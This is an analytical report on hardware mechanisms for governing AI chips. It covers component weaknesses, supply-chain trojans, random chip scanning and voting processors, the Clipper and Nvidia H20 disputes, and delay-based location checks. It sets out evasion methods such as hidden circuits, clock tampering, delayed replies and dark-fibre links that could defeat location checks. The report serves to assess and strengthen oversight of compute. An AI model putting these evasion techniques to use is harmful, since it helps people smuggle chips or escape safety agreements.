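Forged messages would also undermine the operation count. An attacker could send the results of a hidden computation under an honest device's name, with a list that omitted that computation. The recipient would accept the list, and the final total would be too low. The occasional signatures that Petrie and Aarne propose could reveal the forgery afterwards, but the chips might already have used the forged data.

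### Unsolved problems in each component

O'Gara and colleagues review the components that governance hardware would need. Most already exist in ordinary computers, but their designers planned for different attackers. The table lists the problems the researchers considered unsolved in 2025.

| Component | Purpose | Unsolved problem |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic module | Stores keys and signs messages | Stopping physical attacks, and leaks through power use or emissions |
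| Trusted execution environment | Runs checks in private | Resisting an untrusted operator; combining reports from many GPUs |
| Monotonic counter | Keeps a total that can only rise | Saving the right total when the power fails |
| Secure meter | Measures computation and data traffic | Preventing resets, and changes to readings after they leave the meter |
| Secure memory | Keeps keys and records without power | Preventing alteration while allowing frequent updates |
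| Real-time clock | Tells the device when a licence expires | Resisting attempts to slow it down or speed it up |
| Tamper protection | Prevents or detects interference | Adapting methods from low-power chips to hot, fast AI chips |
| Offline power source | Keeps the sensors running | Lasting through shipping and storage; surviving removal of the battery |

Permanent memory is slow and wears out, so a chip cannot save the counter's total after every operation. If it saves once an hour, a power cut could erase almost an hour of recorded work, which would give an owner a reason to cause power cuts. O'Gara and colleagues suggest a capacitor that stores enough energy to save the latest total as the power fails, but the capacitor would then need protection too.

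One proposal for tamper-resistant enclosures pairs a large outer battery, which staff can replace, with a smaller one inside the enclosure. If somebody removed the outer battery, the inner one would trigger the tamper response after a delay long enough for maintenance. An attacker would have the same amount of time to work before the response began.

Securing each component separately is not enough, because a cryptographic module will still validly sign a reading that someone has altered on its way from the meter. O'Gara and colleagues call for protecting the whole system, including the connections between chips, and for components that operate only with parts they recognise. They also want defences that check and trigger one another, so that attackers cannot study each one in isolation. Petrie is a co-author, so the paper's broad agreement with the flexHEG reports is not fully independent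 confirmation.

### How the design changed between 2024 and 2025

The first proposals were much more ambitious. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a short memo from August 2024, required that there be no technically viable way to bypass the check without permanently disabling the device, even through highly sophisticated tampering. According to the memo, governments would not need chip registries, location checks or "even human inspections", because the chips would enforce the rules themselves.

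In the interim report, dated the same month, Petrie and colleagues were more cautious about the hardware, writing that it was unclear whether nation states could compromise the best enclosures. By April 2025, Petrie and Aarne thought nation states likely could. The technical report does not explain the change, but it recommends starting with tamper-evident enclosures, whereas the 2024 design relied on tamper-responsive ones.

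In the 2025 overview, Petrie and colleagues attribute the original vision to one of their co-authors, David "davidad" Dalrymple. Under that vision, authorities would not even need to know who owned a chip. Petrie and colleagues consider this infeasible, at least for early versions, because a chip cannot observe malicious intent and nobody can yet define many safety properties precisely enough for a chip to check them. Authorities would therefore need some information from owners. The vision also required essentially flawless software and tamper protection, and nobody could justify that much trust in a technology before it had seen wide use. Occasional inspections are therefore "likely a practical necessity", and inspectors need a registry to find the chips.

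Dalrymple's vision also included permanent limits on future rules, for example to prevent governments from later forcing chips to report to them. The device would need a layer of firmware that nobody could update and a formal definition of every kind of rule it should reject. An error in that layer would be permanent. Petrie and colleagues point out that even if engineers could build it, the people in charge of the rules might not agree to limit their own power. Petrie and colleagues now think the best way to preserve the spirit of the original vision is to use flexHEG mainly for verification, with no forced updates.

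This retreat is sensible, but it gives up much of what made the first proposal attractive. Owners would have to reveal where their chips are and admit inspectors, and the system would depend on people the original design was meant to replace. For enforcement, the overview still calls for enclosures that can resist "even highly-motivated nation states", which the best enclosures of 2025 probably could not do.

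### Five trusted parties and parts

The four-step scale gives the following grades to the two documents that treat the hardware in most detail.

| Dependency | Petrie and Aarne | O'Gara and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | Named | Named |
| Repair staff | Named | Named |
| Device clock | Named | Analysed |
| Tamper sensors | Analysed | Analysed |
| People who write the rules | Analysed | Analysed |

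Both documents recommend inspections, and O'Gara and colleagues accept that these can only be so thorough. Neither document discusses what would happen if an owner bribed an inspector. Repair staff get the same grade because both documents note that maintenance conflicts with a sealed enclosure, but neither discusses the consequences of a dishonest repair.

Petrie and Aarne ask for a reliable clock but don't discuss how an owner might interfere with it. O'Gara and colleagues consider attempts to change the clock's speed by altering the temperature or power supply, and suggest that the device delete its keys if it detects such tampering. If an owner could make the clock run at half speed, a three-month licence would last six months, and the owner could ignore a new rule for twice as long.

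The top grades for the people who write the rules reflect different failures in the two analyses. Petrie and Aarne focus on honest mistakes, such as miscounted operations. O'Gara and colleagues are more concerned that officials could abuse the rules to expand surveillance or suppress lawful work. They propose legal limits on officials' powers, a review at least once a year, and chips that reject any update not approved by several countries.

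## Trust in the chip's designers and manufacturers

A rule that several countries must approve each update protects an owner only if the circuit that counts their signatures works correctly. One company designs that circuit, another makes it, and several more handle it before it reaches a data centre. The enclosure can't protect against a weakness that any of them builds in before the chip is sealed inside.

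### How a hidden weakness gets into a chip

An Nvidia H100 has about 80 billion transistors. A hidden circuit of 8,000 transistors would be one ten-millionth of the chip, and if it did nothing until it received a particular signal, ordinary tests would probably miss it. Somebody might want to use such a circuit to stop the meter that counts a licensed chip's work.

An engineer could add a deliberate weakness during design. So could a supplier, since chip companies buy many ready-made circuit blocks, or anyone who can tamper with the software that turns a design into a layout. Every chip of that model would then have the weakness, and it might pass for an honest mistake. For example, Petrie and Aarne note that the encryption they consider for traffic between flexHEG devices can expose its key if a device reuses, even once, a number that is supposed to be unique. A deliberate fault in the numbering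 would look like any other bug to an auditor.

The factory prints the circuit onto silicon with masks, which work like stencils. Altering a mask changes every chip printed with it but leaves the design files unchanged. Other companies then package the chip, test it and mount it on a board, where someone could swap a part or leave one out. If the guarantee processor is a separate part, someone could divert some of the accelerators before it is installed. Petrie and Aarne say putting the processor on the same mask as the AI chip would make this harder. But they estimate that chips with built-in flexHEG hardware would displace older ones in leading AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after the manufacturer starts work. A part that fits existing chips would arrive sooner but might need a more secure supply chain.

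A worker who copies the device key during key loading leaves no mark on the chip, so even a perfect examination of the silicon would not reveal the copying.

Intel's *Supply Chain Threats Against Integrated Circuits* (2020) notes that some attacks are specific to one stage of a chip's life, while others may be possible at any stage. Attackers can also work together, and NIST, the US standards agency, says a supply-chain analysis should measure the added danger from collusion. For instance, a designer might leave an apparently unused connection on the chip, and an accomplice in assembly might wire it up. An auditor who saw only one change could easily think it harmless.

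### The NSA's threat catalogue

On 25 August 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) published a catalogue of threats to application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), which are chips built for one purpose. The NSA's *DoD Microelectronics Guidance* lists it beside a companion report on best practices. According to IC News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*, the catalogue sorts the ways an adversary could compromise a chip into 18 categories. The article names four of them, which are design requirements, IT systems, design software and third-party circuit blocks. An attacker could exploit any of these four before the factory receives the design.

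The companion report covers more stages of the chip's life. According to the chip-technology company Rambus, it covers everything from the first requirements through manufacturing, testing, packaging and delivery to the user documentation. It is the first of three planned reports, one for each level of assurance defined in the NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2022). A chip's level depends on how critical it is to the system that uses it, and on how much national harm would follow if that whole system failed or an adversary subverted it. Level 1 is for systems whose failure would reduce a government capability but leave essential capabilities available.

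Jamison (2026) writes in *NSA Issues New Guidance to Address ASIC Security Threats* that the reports will rate each threat by the access, technology and resources an attacker needs, how much the attack could achieve, and how reliably the attacker could target it. These factors can conflict. A weakness in the design reaches every chip, including those the attacker's own country buys, while a swapped component can reach one chosen customer but requires access to that customer's shipment.

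The guidance would apply only partly to governance hardware. According to Rambus, the Level 1 report mainly addresses packages that contain a single piece of silicon, excludes the firmware that runs on the chip, and generally treats confidentiality as a separate matter. A leading AI accelerator combines several pieces of silicon in one package, so the report suits a standalone guarantee processor better than the accelerator that processor monitors. Treating confidentiality separately is also a limitation, because a copied device key is a loss of confidentiality in a chip that is otherwise sound.

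### Motives on both sides of an agreement

A regulated state might want a hidden weakness so it can compute more than the rules allow. The weakness could be a meter that stops on command, or a guarantee processor that approves any job containing a secret marker. The state could then stay in the agreement, pass inspections and still train a forbidden model.

A regulating state might want to spy on a rival's AI work, slow it down, or switch it off in a crisis. A close precedent is Crypto AG, a Swiss company that the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned from 1970. It sold weakened encryption machines to dozens of governments that thought the machines would protect them from foreign spies.

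Under a treaty between rivals, each state would have both motives, because it would have its own chips checked and rely on checks of the other's. But a state that plants a weakness cannot be sure of being the only one to use it, since a rival or a criminal may find it.

### Six assumptions about chip makers

Blockchain developers have a similar problem because they want to run programs on strangers' computers without trusting any company, but the trusted execution environments (TEEs) they use require trust in the chip's manufacturer. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) lists six assumptions that users of such chips make and sets a research challenge for each. The "root secret" in the table is the secret from which a chip derives its other keys.

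| What users assume today | What Bellemare wants instead |
|---|---|
| The design is as secure as the maker claims | A public design that does not rely on secrecy |
| The factory made the chip to that design | A way for outsiders to check the physical chip |
| Nobody learned the root secret during manufacture | A root secret that no party ever knows |
| Nobody with physical access can extract the root secret cheaply or easily | A chip that can use the secret without revealing anything about it |
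| Protected computations do not leak data, for example through power use | Protection against such leaks |
| Nobody can forge an attestation | Attestations that a verifier can trace to a chip of known design |

Bellemare favours physically unclonable functions for keeping the key secret, as the third assumption requires. The manufacturer cannot predict or control the physical irregularities that produce the key, so it has no list of keys to lose or sell. But a dishonest manufacturer could add a circuit that reads the key later and leaks it, so the third assumption is safe only if the second also holds. Sanctum, an earlier research design that Bellemare discusses, assumed that the manufacturer might try to read the secret but would still build the chip correctly. Bellemare assumes that the manufacturer and its suppliers may try to read the secret and may also build the chip incorrectly.

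Bellemare also doubts one of the flexHEG options, Petrie and Aarne's suggestion to use functions that can produce many keys. According to Bellemare, this type has suffered several attacks, most notably with machine learning, and nobody has yet shown it to be secure. The type that produces only a few keys is already in wide commercial use and for now looks like the safer choice, even though the device must expose the same key repeatedly.

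### Scanning chips at random

Petrie and Aarne propose three remedies for distrust of the guarantee processor's makers. The first is to publish the processor's design, let anyone analyse it, and compare it with physical scans of randomly selected chips. If a proportion *p* of the chips have a hidden alteration, a random sample of *n* chips has a 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of including at least one of them. A sample of 300 chips therefore has about a 95 percent chance of including an altered chip if 1 percent are altered, but only about a 26 percent chance if 0.1 percent are.

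| Share of chips with the alteration | Chance of finding one in 300 scans | Chance of finding one in 3,000 scans |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 3% | 26% |

If an attacker alters a tenth as many chips, inspectors have to scan ten times as many for the same chance of finding one. Large samples are expensive because a laboratory has to strip down and destroy each chip to photograph every layer with an electron microscope. At $30,000 each, 300 AI accelerators would cost $9 million, not including the microscopy. A small guarantee processor would be much cheaper to destroy, which is a good reason to keep it separate from the accelerator. Bellemare also mentions an infrared technique, developed by the hardware researcher Andrew Huang, that can leave the chip intact but shows less detail.

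These percentages hold only if the selection is random. A manufacturer that knows which chips the inspectors will take can give them clean ones, and a courier can swap in clean chips on the way to the laboratory.

The scan must also be able to detect the alteration. Some alterations change how a transistor behaves without changing its shape, so an ordinary image may not show them. If scans detect only one in ten of the altered chips they examine, the 95 percent in the first row falls to 26 percent. If they cannot detect the alteration at all, scanning more chips does not help.

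The laboratory has to be honest, because it could hide an alteration or invent one to discredit a rival. Two states could each draw a sample and scan it in their own laboratories, but if one reported a trojan, the other could not repeat the test because the scan would have destroyed the chip. They would need to agree beforehand on how to preserve the evidence, for example by having both sides' technicians present throughout.

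Finally, the reference design must be correct. Scans test whether the factory followed the published design, so if somebody hid a weakness in that design, every chip will still pass. Only people who study the design itself can discover the weakness.

Random scans are more likely to detect tampering when many chips are altered, so their usefulness depends on the attacker's motive. A state that wants to escape a limit on training has to alter many of its own chips, so inspectors who sample those chips have a good chance of finding one, but a state that wants to sabotage a particular rival laboratory may need to alter very few. If it alters 100 chips out of a million, a sample of 300 from the whole production run has only a 3 percent chance of including one. But if all 100 go to the same customer in a delivery of 2,000, that customer has about a 95 percent chance of finding one by scanning 59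 chips. Buyers should therefore draw their own samples after delivery instead of relying on a check at the factory.

Even with a flawless guarantee processor, the design of the AI chip beside it would remain a trade secret. An interlock would make it harder to hide the AI chip's work, and might block some hidden commands from outside. It would not stop a circuit inside the AI chip from shutting the chip down on a certain date, because such a circuit needs no command.

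### Reprogrammable logic and voting processors

The second remedy is to run some or all of the checks on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip with a grid of general-purpose logic cells. A configuration file loaded after manufacture determines what the cells do, so the factory need not know which ones will count signatures or check a rule. Petrie and Aarne give three advantages: outsiders can audit the configuration, the regular grid may make physical irregularities easier to spot, and operators can use different configurations that do the same job. The part of the grid that a trojan targets may then contain nothing useful to the attacker.

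That is an obstacle to an attacker in the factory, but it moves some of the risk to the configuration file and the circuit that loads it. Somebody has to protect the file and ensure that the chip loads the right one. The loading circuit is itself fixed, and its manufacturer may keep the design secret. The NSA's guidance includes a separate threat catalogue for FPGAs, which the agency updated in May 2024, so it evidently does not regard reprogrammable chips as safe by default.

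The third remedy is to buy guarantee processors from several manufacturers, run the same instructions on all of them, and compare the results inside the device. With three processors, the device could detect a disagreement and follow the majority result. Engineers use a similar technique, called lock-step, to keep safety-critical machines working when a component fails. Those failures are mostly accidental, but attackers can make two processors give the same wrong answer.

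In a footnote, Petrie and Aarne warn that using several manufacturers may increase the risk that a single compromised processor sabotages the chip. If each of three manufacturers independently had a 5 percent chance of supplying a compromised processor, the chance that at least two were compromised, and could outvote the third, would be about 0.7 percent, compared with 5 percent for a single processor. But the chance that the device contained at least one compromised processor would rise from 5 percent to about 14 percent.

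One malicious processor out of three cannot win a fair vote, but it could still leak data that all three receive or damage the power supply they share. With only two processors, a malicious one could stop the chip by disagreeing, since there would be no majority. Voting therefore helps most against false approvals, and may make matters worse for an owner who mainly fears espionage or a shutdown. Designers could reduce these risks by giving each processor its own power supply and access to as little data as possible, but the owner would still have to trust whoever makes the part that counts the votes.

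The 0.7 percent figure also depends on the manufacturers being independent. If all three send their designs to the same factory in Taiwan, one group of dishonest workers could alter all three processors. Separate factories would help, but a weakness in a shared design would still make all three processors give the same wrong answer.

### The Clipper chip

Technical remedies may not persuade an owner who distrusts the government behind a mechanism. CNAS's cautionary example, the Clipper chip, had this problem. The NSA designed the chip to encrypt telephone calls while allowing the authorities to listen with legal permission, and the Clinton administration announced it in 1993. Two federal agencies would each hold part of every chip's key, so neither could decrypt a call alone.

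This arrangement protected callers from one dishonest agency, but both agencies answered to the same government. The encryption method was also secret, so the public could not check it. In 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could keep the encryption while blocking the government's access. Clipper therefore put the public's privacy at risk without reliably giving the police access to calls. Few people bought it, and the government soon abandoned the plan.

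Apple's Secure Enclave, which CNAS cites as a good example, differs from Clipper in who holds the secret. According to Bellemare, it creates its root secret with a random number generator on the chip, so no outside agency needs to keep a copy. It also protects the person who bought the phone. A governance mechanism can create its secret the same way, but it can only partly protect the chip's owner, because it exists to give someone else assurance about that owner. Clipper's access was at least announced openly. An open design would let outsiders check that a governance chip contains only the functions its makers have announced, but the owner might still object to those functions.

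### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

In 2025 this distrust affected a chip already on sale, Nvidia's H20. Nvidia had designed it for China, with less computing power than its best chips, to comply with US export limits. On 31 July, shortly after the US government said it would allow H20 sales to resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks. The regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking functions on exported chips. It also said American AI experts had revealed that the technology for tracking Nvidia's chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 contained either function.

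Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, published a longer denial. He also opposed adding kill switches in future, arguing that they would help hackers, and cited the Clipper chip as a warning.

The accusation was weak, since a proposal to add a function is not evidence that the function exists. But outsiders could not confirm Nvidia's denial, because the H20's design is proprietary. Supporters of hardware-enabled mechanisms unintentionally made Nvidia's position harder to defend. They argue that today's chips already have most of the security features needed for location checks and licences, in order to persuade US officials that these measures are practical, but suspicious Chinese officials can treat the same argument as a reason not to buy the chips.

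If Congress required a tracking function, Nvidia could no longer deny that its chips had one. It would have to convince Chinese customers that the function only reported a location, which is harder to prove.

### New weaknesses and existing powers

Reber's objection applies even if the chip's owner knows about the shutdown circuit and a court supervises its use, because any circuit that can stop a chip gives attackers a target. Bellemare quotes a related worry from the writer Cory Doctorow. Designers hide a security controller's activity from the rest of the computer so that attackers cannot bypass it. If criminals or a government then take over the controller, the owner may be unable to detect or stop what it is doing. FlexHEG devices have the same problem physically, because the enclosure that prevents tampering also prevents honest owners from checking for a backdoor.

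Modern chips, however, already contain many such controllers. Petrie and Aarne give the example of the Intel Management Engine, a closed and deliberately obscure processor inside many Intel chips. Intel uses it to prevent theft and to license the chip's capabilities, functions close to those that governance proposals call for. Some of the security logic on the small processors inside Nvidia's GPUs appears to have a formal proof of correctness. IAPS expected that a location check could use the security modules already in Nvidia and AMD chips. Nvidia can sign new firmware for its GPUs, so an owner who fears a hidden shutdown command already has to trust the company not to send one.

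The argument from existing features is strongest for location checks. If a chip can already sign messages, having it sign one more adds little new power, provided the signing firmware is sound and the reply contains nothing else. The argument is much weaker for licences. Nvidia may already be able to disable a chip with a malicious update, but that would take a deliberate act, and the owner could refuse to install the update. A licensed chip stops working unless its licence keeps being renewed, so an attacker only has to block the next licence.

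## How reply times limit a chip's location

A delay-based location check needs only one more signed message from the chip, its reply to a landmark server.

### Why timing is harder to fake than GPS

GPS can place a receiver within about 3 metres, whereas Brass and Aarne, in IAPS's 2024 paper, expect location estimates based on reply times to be off by roughly 10 to 1,000 km. But a GPS receiver calculates its own position from unencrypted signals, so an owner who broadcasts false ones can make a receiver report the wrong place without tampering with it. Researchers from the University of Texas steered a yacht off course this way while its instruments showed nothing wrong. Receivers that resist false signals typically need extra antennas or gyroscopes, and an AI chip has little room for them. GPS signals also often don't get through data centre walls, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location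 Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025).

A regulator could instead infer the chip's location from its network address, as streaming services do to decide which films a viewer may watch. The owner can defeat this by sending the traffic through a computer in another country. Wifi and mobile phone signals have a similar weakness, and the chip would need an antenna to receive them. IAPS cites a researcher who spent less than $120 on an attack against this kind of location service.

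An owner who fakes a GPS position or network address can claim that a chip is on another continent about as easily as in the next town. Reply times limit such false claims because the owner can delay a reply but cannot make a signal travel faster than light.

### From milliseconds to kilometres

Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 km per second, two thirds of its speed in a vacuum. That is 200 km per millisecond, which gives the bound:

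**maximum distance in kilometres = one-way time in milliseconds × 200**

If a signal takes 10 milliseconds to get from the chip to the landmark, the chip is within 2,000 km of it. It may be much closer, because cables rarely run straight and routers add delays. In an example from IAPS, data travels 11,050 km from Moscow to New York, which are about 7,500 km apart. Such detours make the calculated radius larger than necessary, but the chip is still within it.

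Measuring the one-way time directly would require the chip to record when it sent the message, using a clock that agreed with the server's. A disagreement of one millisecond would change the calculated distance by 200 km, and an owner who could set the chip's clock ahead could make the message's travel time seem shorter. The server therefore usually times the whole round trip on its own clock and divides by two. The resulting distance limit holds even if the signal returns by a different route. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal covers at most 2,000 km in total, so the chip cannot be more than 1,000 km away.

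The round trip also includes the time the chip spends signing its reply, and each millisecond of signing adds 100 km to the radius. The server can subtract signing time to shrink the circle, but it can safely subtract only the shortest time in which anyone could produce the signature. If it subtracts 5 milliseconds and the owner finds a way to sign in 2, the chip could be up to 300 km outside the circle.

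The hardware fingerprints proposed by Tee and Happel make this problem much worse because they take 2.9 seconds to compute. Unless this time is subtracted from the reply time, it adds 290,000 km to the radius, about seven times the Earth's circumference. Tee and Happel also point out that if the computing time varies from run to run, an owner can hide extra travel time in the variation. A variation of 10 milliseconds can hide 1,000 km.

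The chip could do the timing instead. Petrie and colleagues describe a variant in which a flexHEG device contacts the landmark, measures the delay, and attests only that it is in a permitted area. This protects the owner's privacy, since the landmark need not learn which device contacted it. But the result depends on the device's clock, so an owner who slowed the clock to half speed would halve the apparent distance.

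### The Osaka landmark

IAPS works through a hypothetical case using real delays between data centres. A Japanese company buys a controlled chip, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. The average one-way time is 4.665 milliseconds if the company installs the chip in Tokyo, and 24.24 milliseconds if it resells the chip to a company in Shanghai.

| Chip's true location | One-way time | Radius at the speed of light in fibre | Radius at the speed of light in a vacuum |
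|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 4.665 ms | 933 km | About 1,400 km |
| Shanghai | 24.24 ms | 4,848 km | About 7,270 km |

Based on signal speed in fibre, IAPS concludes that the first chip is not plausibly in China, but that the second could be.

Shanghai is roughly 1,360 km from Osaka, so it lies outside the 933 km circle but inside the 1,400 km circle. The verdict on an honest chip in Tokyo therefore depends on which speed the regulator assumes.

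Even the smaller circle only just misses China. The closest Chinese territory to Osaka is the corner where China meets Russia and North Korea, about 960 km away, which is closer than Shanghai. The circle also covers part of North Korea. IAPS dismisses the possibility that the chip is there because the country is so poorly connected that a chip there would be extremely unlikely to reach Osaka in under 5 milliseconds.

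A closer landmark would make the assumed signal speed matter much less. Tokyo and Osaka are about 400 km apart, so a signal in a straight fibre would take 2 milliseconds. The real signal took 2.3 times as long, so the radius is 2.3 times the true distance if the regulator assumes the speed of light in fibre, or 3.5 times if it assumes the speed of light in a vacuum. At the same ratios, a landmark in Tokyo 50 km from the chip would give a radius of about 117 km or 175 km, either of which would easily exclude China.

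Some permitted locations are so close to a border that reply times cannot easily show which side a chip is on. For example, a landmark in Gdansk could rule out Kaliningrad, about 100 km away in Russia, only if the whole round trip, including the time the chip takes to sign its reply, took less than 1 millisecond. The limit drops to 0.67 milliseconds if the signal is assumed to travel at the speed of light in a vacuum.

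### Estimating a location and ruling one out

IAPS distinguishes estimating a chip's location without knowing beforehand where it might be from showing that the chip is not in a restricted country. Both tasks use the same measurements, but an anti-smuggling check needs only the second.

Estimates of a chip's location rely on typical network delays. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes methods that use past measurements from each landmark to find the location that best fits all the reply times. With excellent landmark coverage, recent methods have a median error of less than 10 km. But the delay on a particular route can be very different from the typical delay for that distance. IAPS reports an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than the 349 milliseconds between Seoul and Bratislava, which is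 about nine times as far away.

A single quick reply can rule out a country if the circle it sets around the landmark does not touch that country. Slow replies to other landmarks do not weaken the result. A slow reply does not show that a chip is far away, however. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) explains that whoever operates the machine can always add delay. A landmark in Shanghai could therefore never prove that a chip had left Shanghai, and only a landmark near the place where the chip is supposed to be could do so.

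The regulator also has to decide what counts as passing. IAPS discusses a 2013 method by Gondree and Peterson that checks whether data are where a cloud company says they are. The company's claim passes if the claimed location falls within the calculated area, whatever else that area contains. By this rule, the chip in Shanghai could pass as a chip in Tokyo, because a circle of 4,848 km around Osaka contains both cities. An export check should pass a chip only if its circle contains no restricted territory. IAPS suggests a fixed limit on reply time for this purpose, and a chip that exceeds it would remain unverified.

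### Slower and faster replies

A chip's owner can slow its replies by delaying them or routing them indirectly, and can speed them up with a better connection. The owner can do either for all landmarks or only some. An attacker who takes over a landmark can make it report false times without interfering with the network.

| Manipulation | Effect on an estimate | Effect on a strict bound |
|---|---|---|
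| Slow every reply | Widens the area where the chip might be | Enlarges every circle, so the chip may stay unverified |
| Slow replies to some landmarks | Can move the estimate to a false location | Enlarges some circles, but the true location stays inside them all |
| Speed up every reply | Can move the estimate, probably towards the densest group of landmarks, and make it look more certain | Can hide the true location only if the signal beats the assumed speed |
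| Speed up replies to some landmarks | Can move the estimate to a false location | Can hide the true location only if the signal beats the assumed speed |
| Send no reply | Leaves the regulator without an estimate | Leaves the chip unverified |

In 2010, before any of the chip proposals, Gill and colleagues showed, according to IAPS, that delaying replies could shift an estimated location by up to 1,000 km with a 74 percent chance of escaping detection. Shorter shifts were even harder to detect. IAPS infers that to fake a specific location reliably, an owner probably needs the chip to be within several hundred kilometres of it. A chip in Kaliningrad could quite easily pass for one in Gdansk. Making a chip in South Africa appear to be in Canada would be much harder, because the owner would have to choose a different delay for each landmark and keep those delays consistent. IAPS thinks a determined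 state could still do it.

Slowing every reply by the same large amount is simpler but conspicuous. AI Frontiers suggests that the resulting area, which could cover the whole globe, would be suspicious. Relying on that alone seems too optimistic, because a chip on a poor route can look just as suspicious. The 356-millisecond reply time between Seoul and Shanghai, for example, would give a radius of 35,600 km, enough to cover the whole Earth.

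Gill and colleagues' result does not apply to a strict bound, because extra delay can only enlarge the circles. An owner who slows the replies of a chip in Shanghai only makes it fail another check. That may be enough for the owner, though, if so many chips with honest owners also fail that nobody investigates.

IAPS also suggests watching for a sudden change in a chip's reply time, which might mean that somebody has moved it. An owner who planned the move could hide this change. The company in Tokyo could add about 20 milliseconds to every reply from the day it installed the chip, then remove the delay when the chip reached Shanghai. The landmark in Osaka would record about 24 milliseconds throughout. A fixed time limit prevents this because the added delay would make the chip fail the check while it was still in Tokyo.

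IAPS's 2026 guide to export checks notes that a chip cannot reply to a landmark server until someone has installed and connected it, so reply times would not reveal that smugglers had diverted it during shipping or storage. The regulator would learn only that an expected chip had never replied.

### Can a private link beat the bound?

Estimates based on ordinary internet delays assume that the owner has no faster connection. Gondree and Peterson say their method needs this assumption, and acknowledge that a company could undermine it by renting dark fibre (cable that has been laid but is unused). According to IAPS, most of the literature makes the same assumption without stating it, and does not calculate how much time an adversary could save.

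Dark fibre is affordable. IAPS estimates that a line from Kaliningrad to Gdansk would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. The messages are tiny, so many chips can share one line. Split among 1,000 chips, the higher price is $117 per chip per month.

In the Osaka case, the public route from Shanghai takes 24.24 milliseconds, but a perfectly straight dark fibre of 1,360 km would take only about 6.8. If the regulator judged distance by the delay on the ordinary route from Tokyo, a reply in 6.8 milliseconds would suggest that the Shanghai chip was about 580 km from Osaka, which could easily be in Japan.

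Leasing a private fibre can't beat the strict bound, however, because the formula already assumes a straight fibre with no congestion, and light travels no faster in a private fibre. At 200 km per millisecond, light covers 1,360 km in 6.8 milliseconds, so the circle still reaches Shanghai.

To beat the bound, the owner needs a signal that does not travel through glass. Radio waves, laser beams in air, and light in newer hollow-core cables all travel at almost the speed of light in a vacuum. A perfect link of this kind from Shanghai to Osaka would take about 4.53 milliseconds, less than the honest reply from Tokyo takes. The formula would then give a radius of 907 km and wrongly rule out China.

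Building such a link would be difficult. The signal could take no more than 4.8 milliseconds, or the circle would reach the nearest part of China. That would leave the owner less than 0.3 milliseconds for detours and equipment. IAPS suspects that converting the signal between fibre and radio or laser might take too long. A single satellite hop at an altitude of 550 km would take about 6 milliseconds and give a radius of about 1,200 km. That circle excludes Shanghai but includes part of north-eastern China, so the check could not confirm that the chip was outside China.

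Distance limits this attack too. Light travels 1.5 times as fast in a vacuum as in fibre, so even a perfect link works only if the chip is less than 1.5 times as far from the landmark as the nearest restricted territory is. For a landmark in Osaka, the limit is about 1,440 km. Shanghai is within that range, but Beijing, about 1,780 km away, is not.

Calculating the chip's maximum distance from the speed of light in a vacuum closes this loophole, whatever link the owner builds. It does not protect against a copied device key.

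### False alarms

The vacuum assumption causes many honest chips to fail the check. IAPS estimates that this could happen "perhaps even in more than 50% of cases", based on what it calls a moderate amount of experimentation with real delays. IAPS calls these results false negatives, but for a regulator looking for smugglers they are false alarms. The figure is rough and applies only to the vacuum version. The fibre version should produce fewer false alarms because its radius is a third smaller for the same reply time.

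Suppose a regulator checks 100,000 chips, 1,000 of which have been smuggled into China. If half of the other 99,000 chips fail the check, the regulator gets 49,500 false alarms and at most 1,000 real ones, so only about 2 percent of the alarms are real. If better landmarks reduced the failure rate among those 99,000 chips to 1 percent, there would be 990 false alarms, and about half of all alarms would be real.

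Congestion varies, so the regulator can reduce its effect by testing each chip a hundred times and using only the fastest reply. Under the vacuum bound, this doesn't help a cheat, because no genuine reply from the chip can arrive before light could have made the trip. The Osaka figures are averages, so the fastest replies would give smaller circles. But repetition does not remove the delay from a cable that takes a long detour, and a chip at the end of one will keep failing the test until someone puts a landmark closer to it.

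A regulator could also adjust the formula to match real delays, and IAPS mentions calibrating landmarks as a possible way to reduce false alarms. This adjustment makes the check vulnerable to dark fibre again. Suppose the regulator notices that ordinary signals rarely cover more than 100 km per millisecond and uses that figure instead of 200. The radius for the chip that is really in Tokyo shrinks to 467 km, too short to reach China. But a chip in Shanghai with a straight dark fibre now gets a radius of 680 km, and it passes too. Nearer landmarks are a better remedy because they reduce false alarms without requiring any assumption about the owner's connection.

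How many false alarms a regulator can tolerate depends on what happens to a chip that fails a location check. IAPS compares an imperfect check to a spam filter, which is useful even though it misses sophisticated attacks. That comparison is reasonable if a failed check only leads to a few questions. But if the chip is region-locked and shuts down, a false alarm could stop a lawful data centre, and a failure rate near 50 percent would be intolerable. In its 2026 guide, IAPS recommends using timing as a first line of detection, followed by a video or on-site inspection when something looks wrong, which suits the method's error rate much better than a shutdown.

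### Tests on real GPUs

Alpay and Alpay tested the method on rented GPUs in 2026, using the speed of light in fibre. In an early run, they measured round-trip times between a machine in Sofia and 30 landmarks. The smallest circle of possible locations had a radius of 3,168 km. The test correctly rejected nine distant cities, including New York and Mumbai, but accepted Reykjavik, about 3,700 km from Sofia.

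Alpay and Alpay got much better results by timing signals sent towards the machine from RIPE Atlas, a public network of measurement devices around the world. For an Nvidia B200, 169 of these devices returned times. One time was physically impossible for the device's registered location, so they discarded it. The other 168 placed the machine within 44 km of its claimed data centre. The nearest device had a round trip of 0.79 milliseconds, which means the machine was at most 79 km away from it. For an older V100, the limit from the nearest device was 298 km, and the method placed the machine only within 270 km of its declared site. Both tests rejected all 11 false locations.

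These results confirm that nearby landmarks matter and that timing can often be precise enough to identify a country. They are much weaker evidence about security, because nobody was trying to fake a location.

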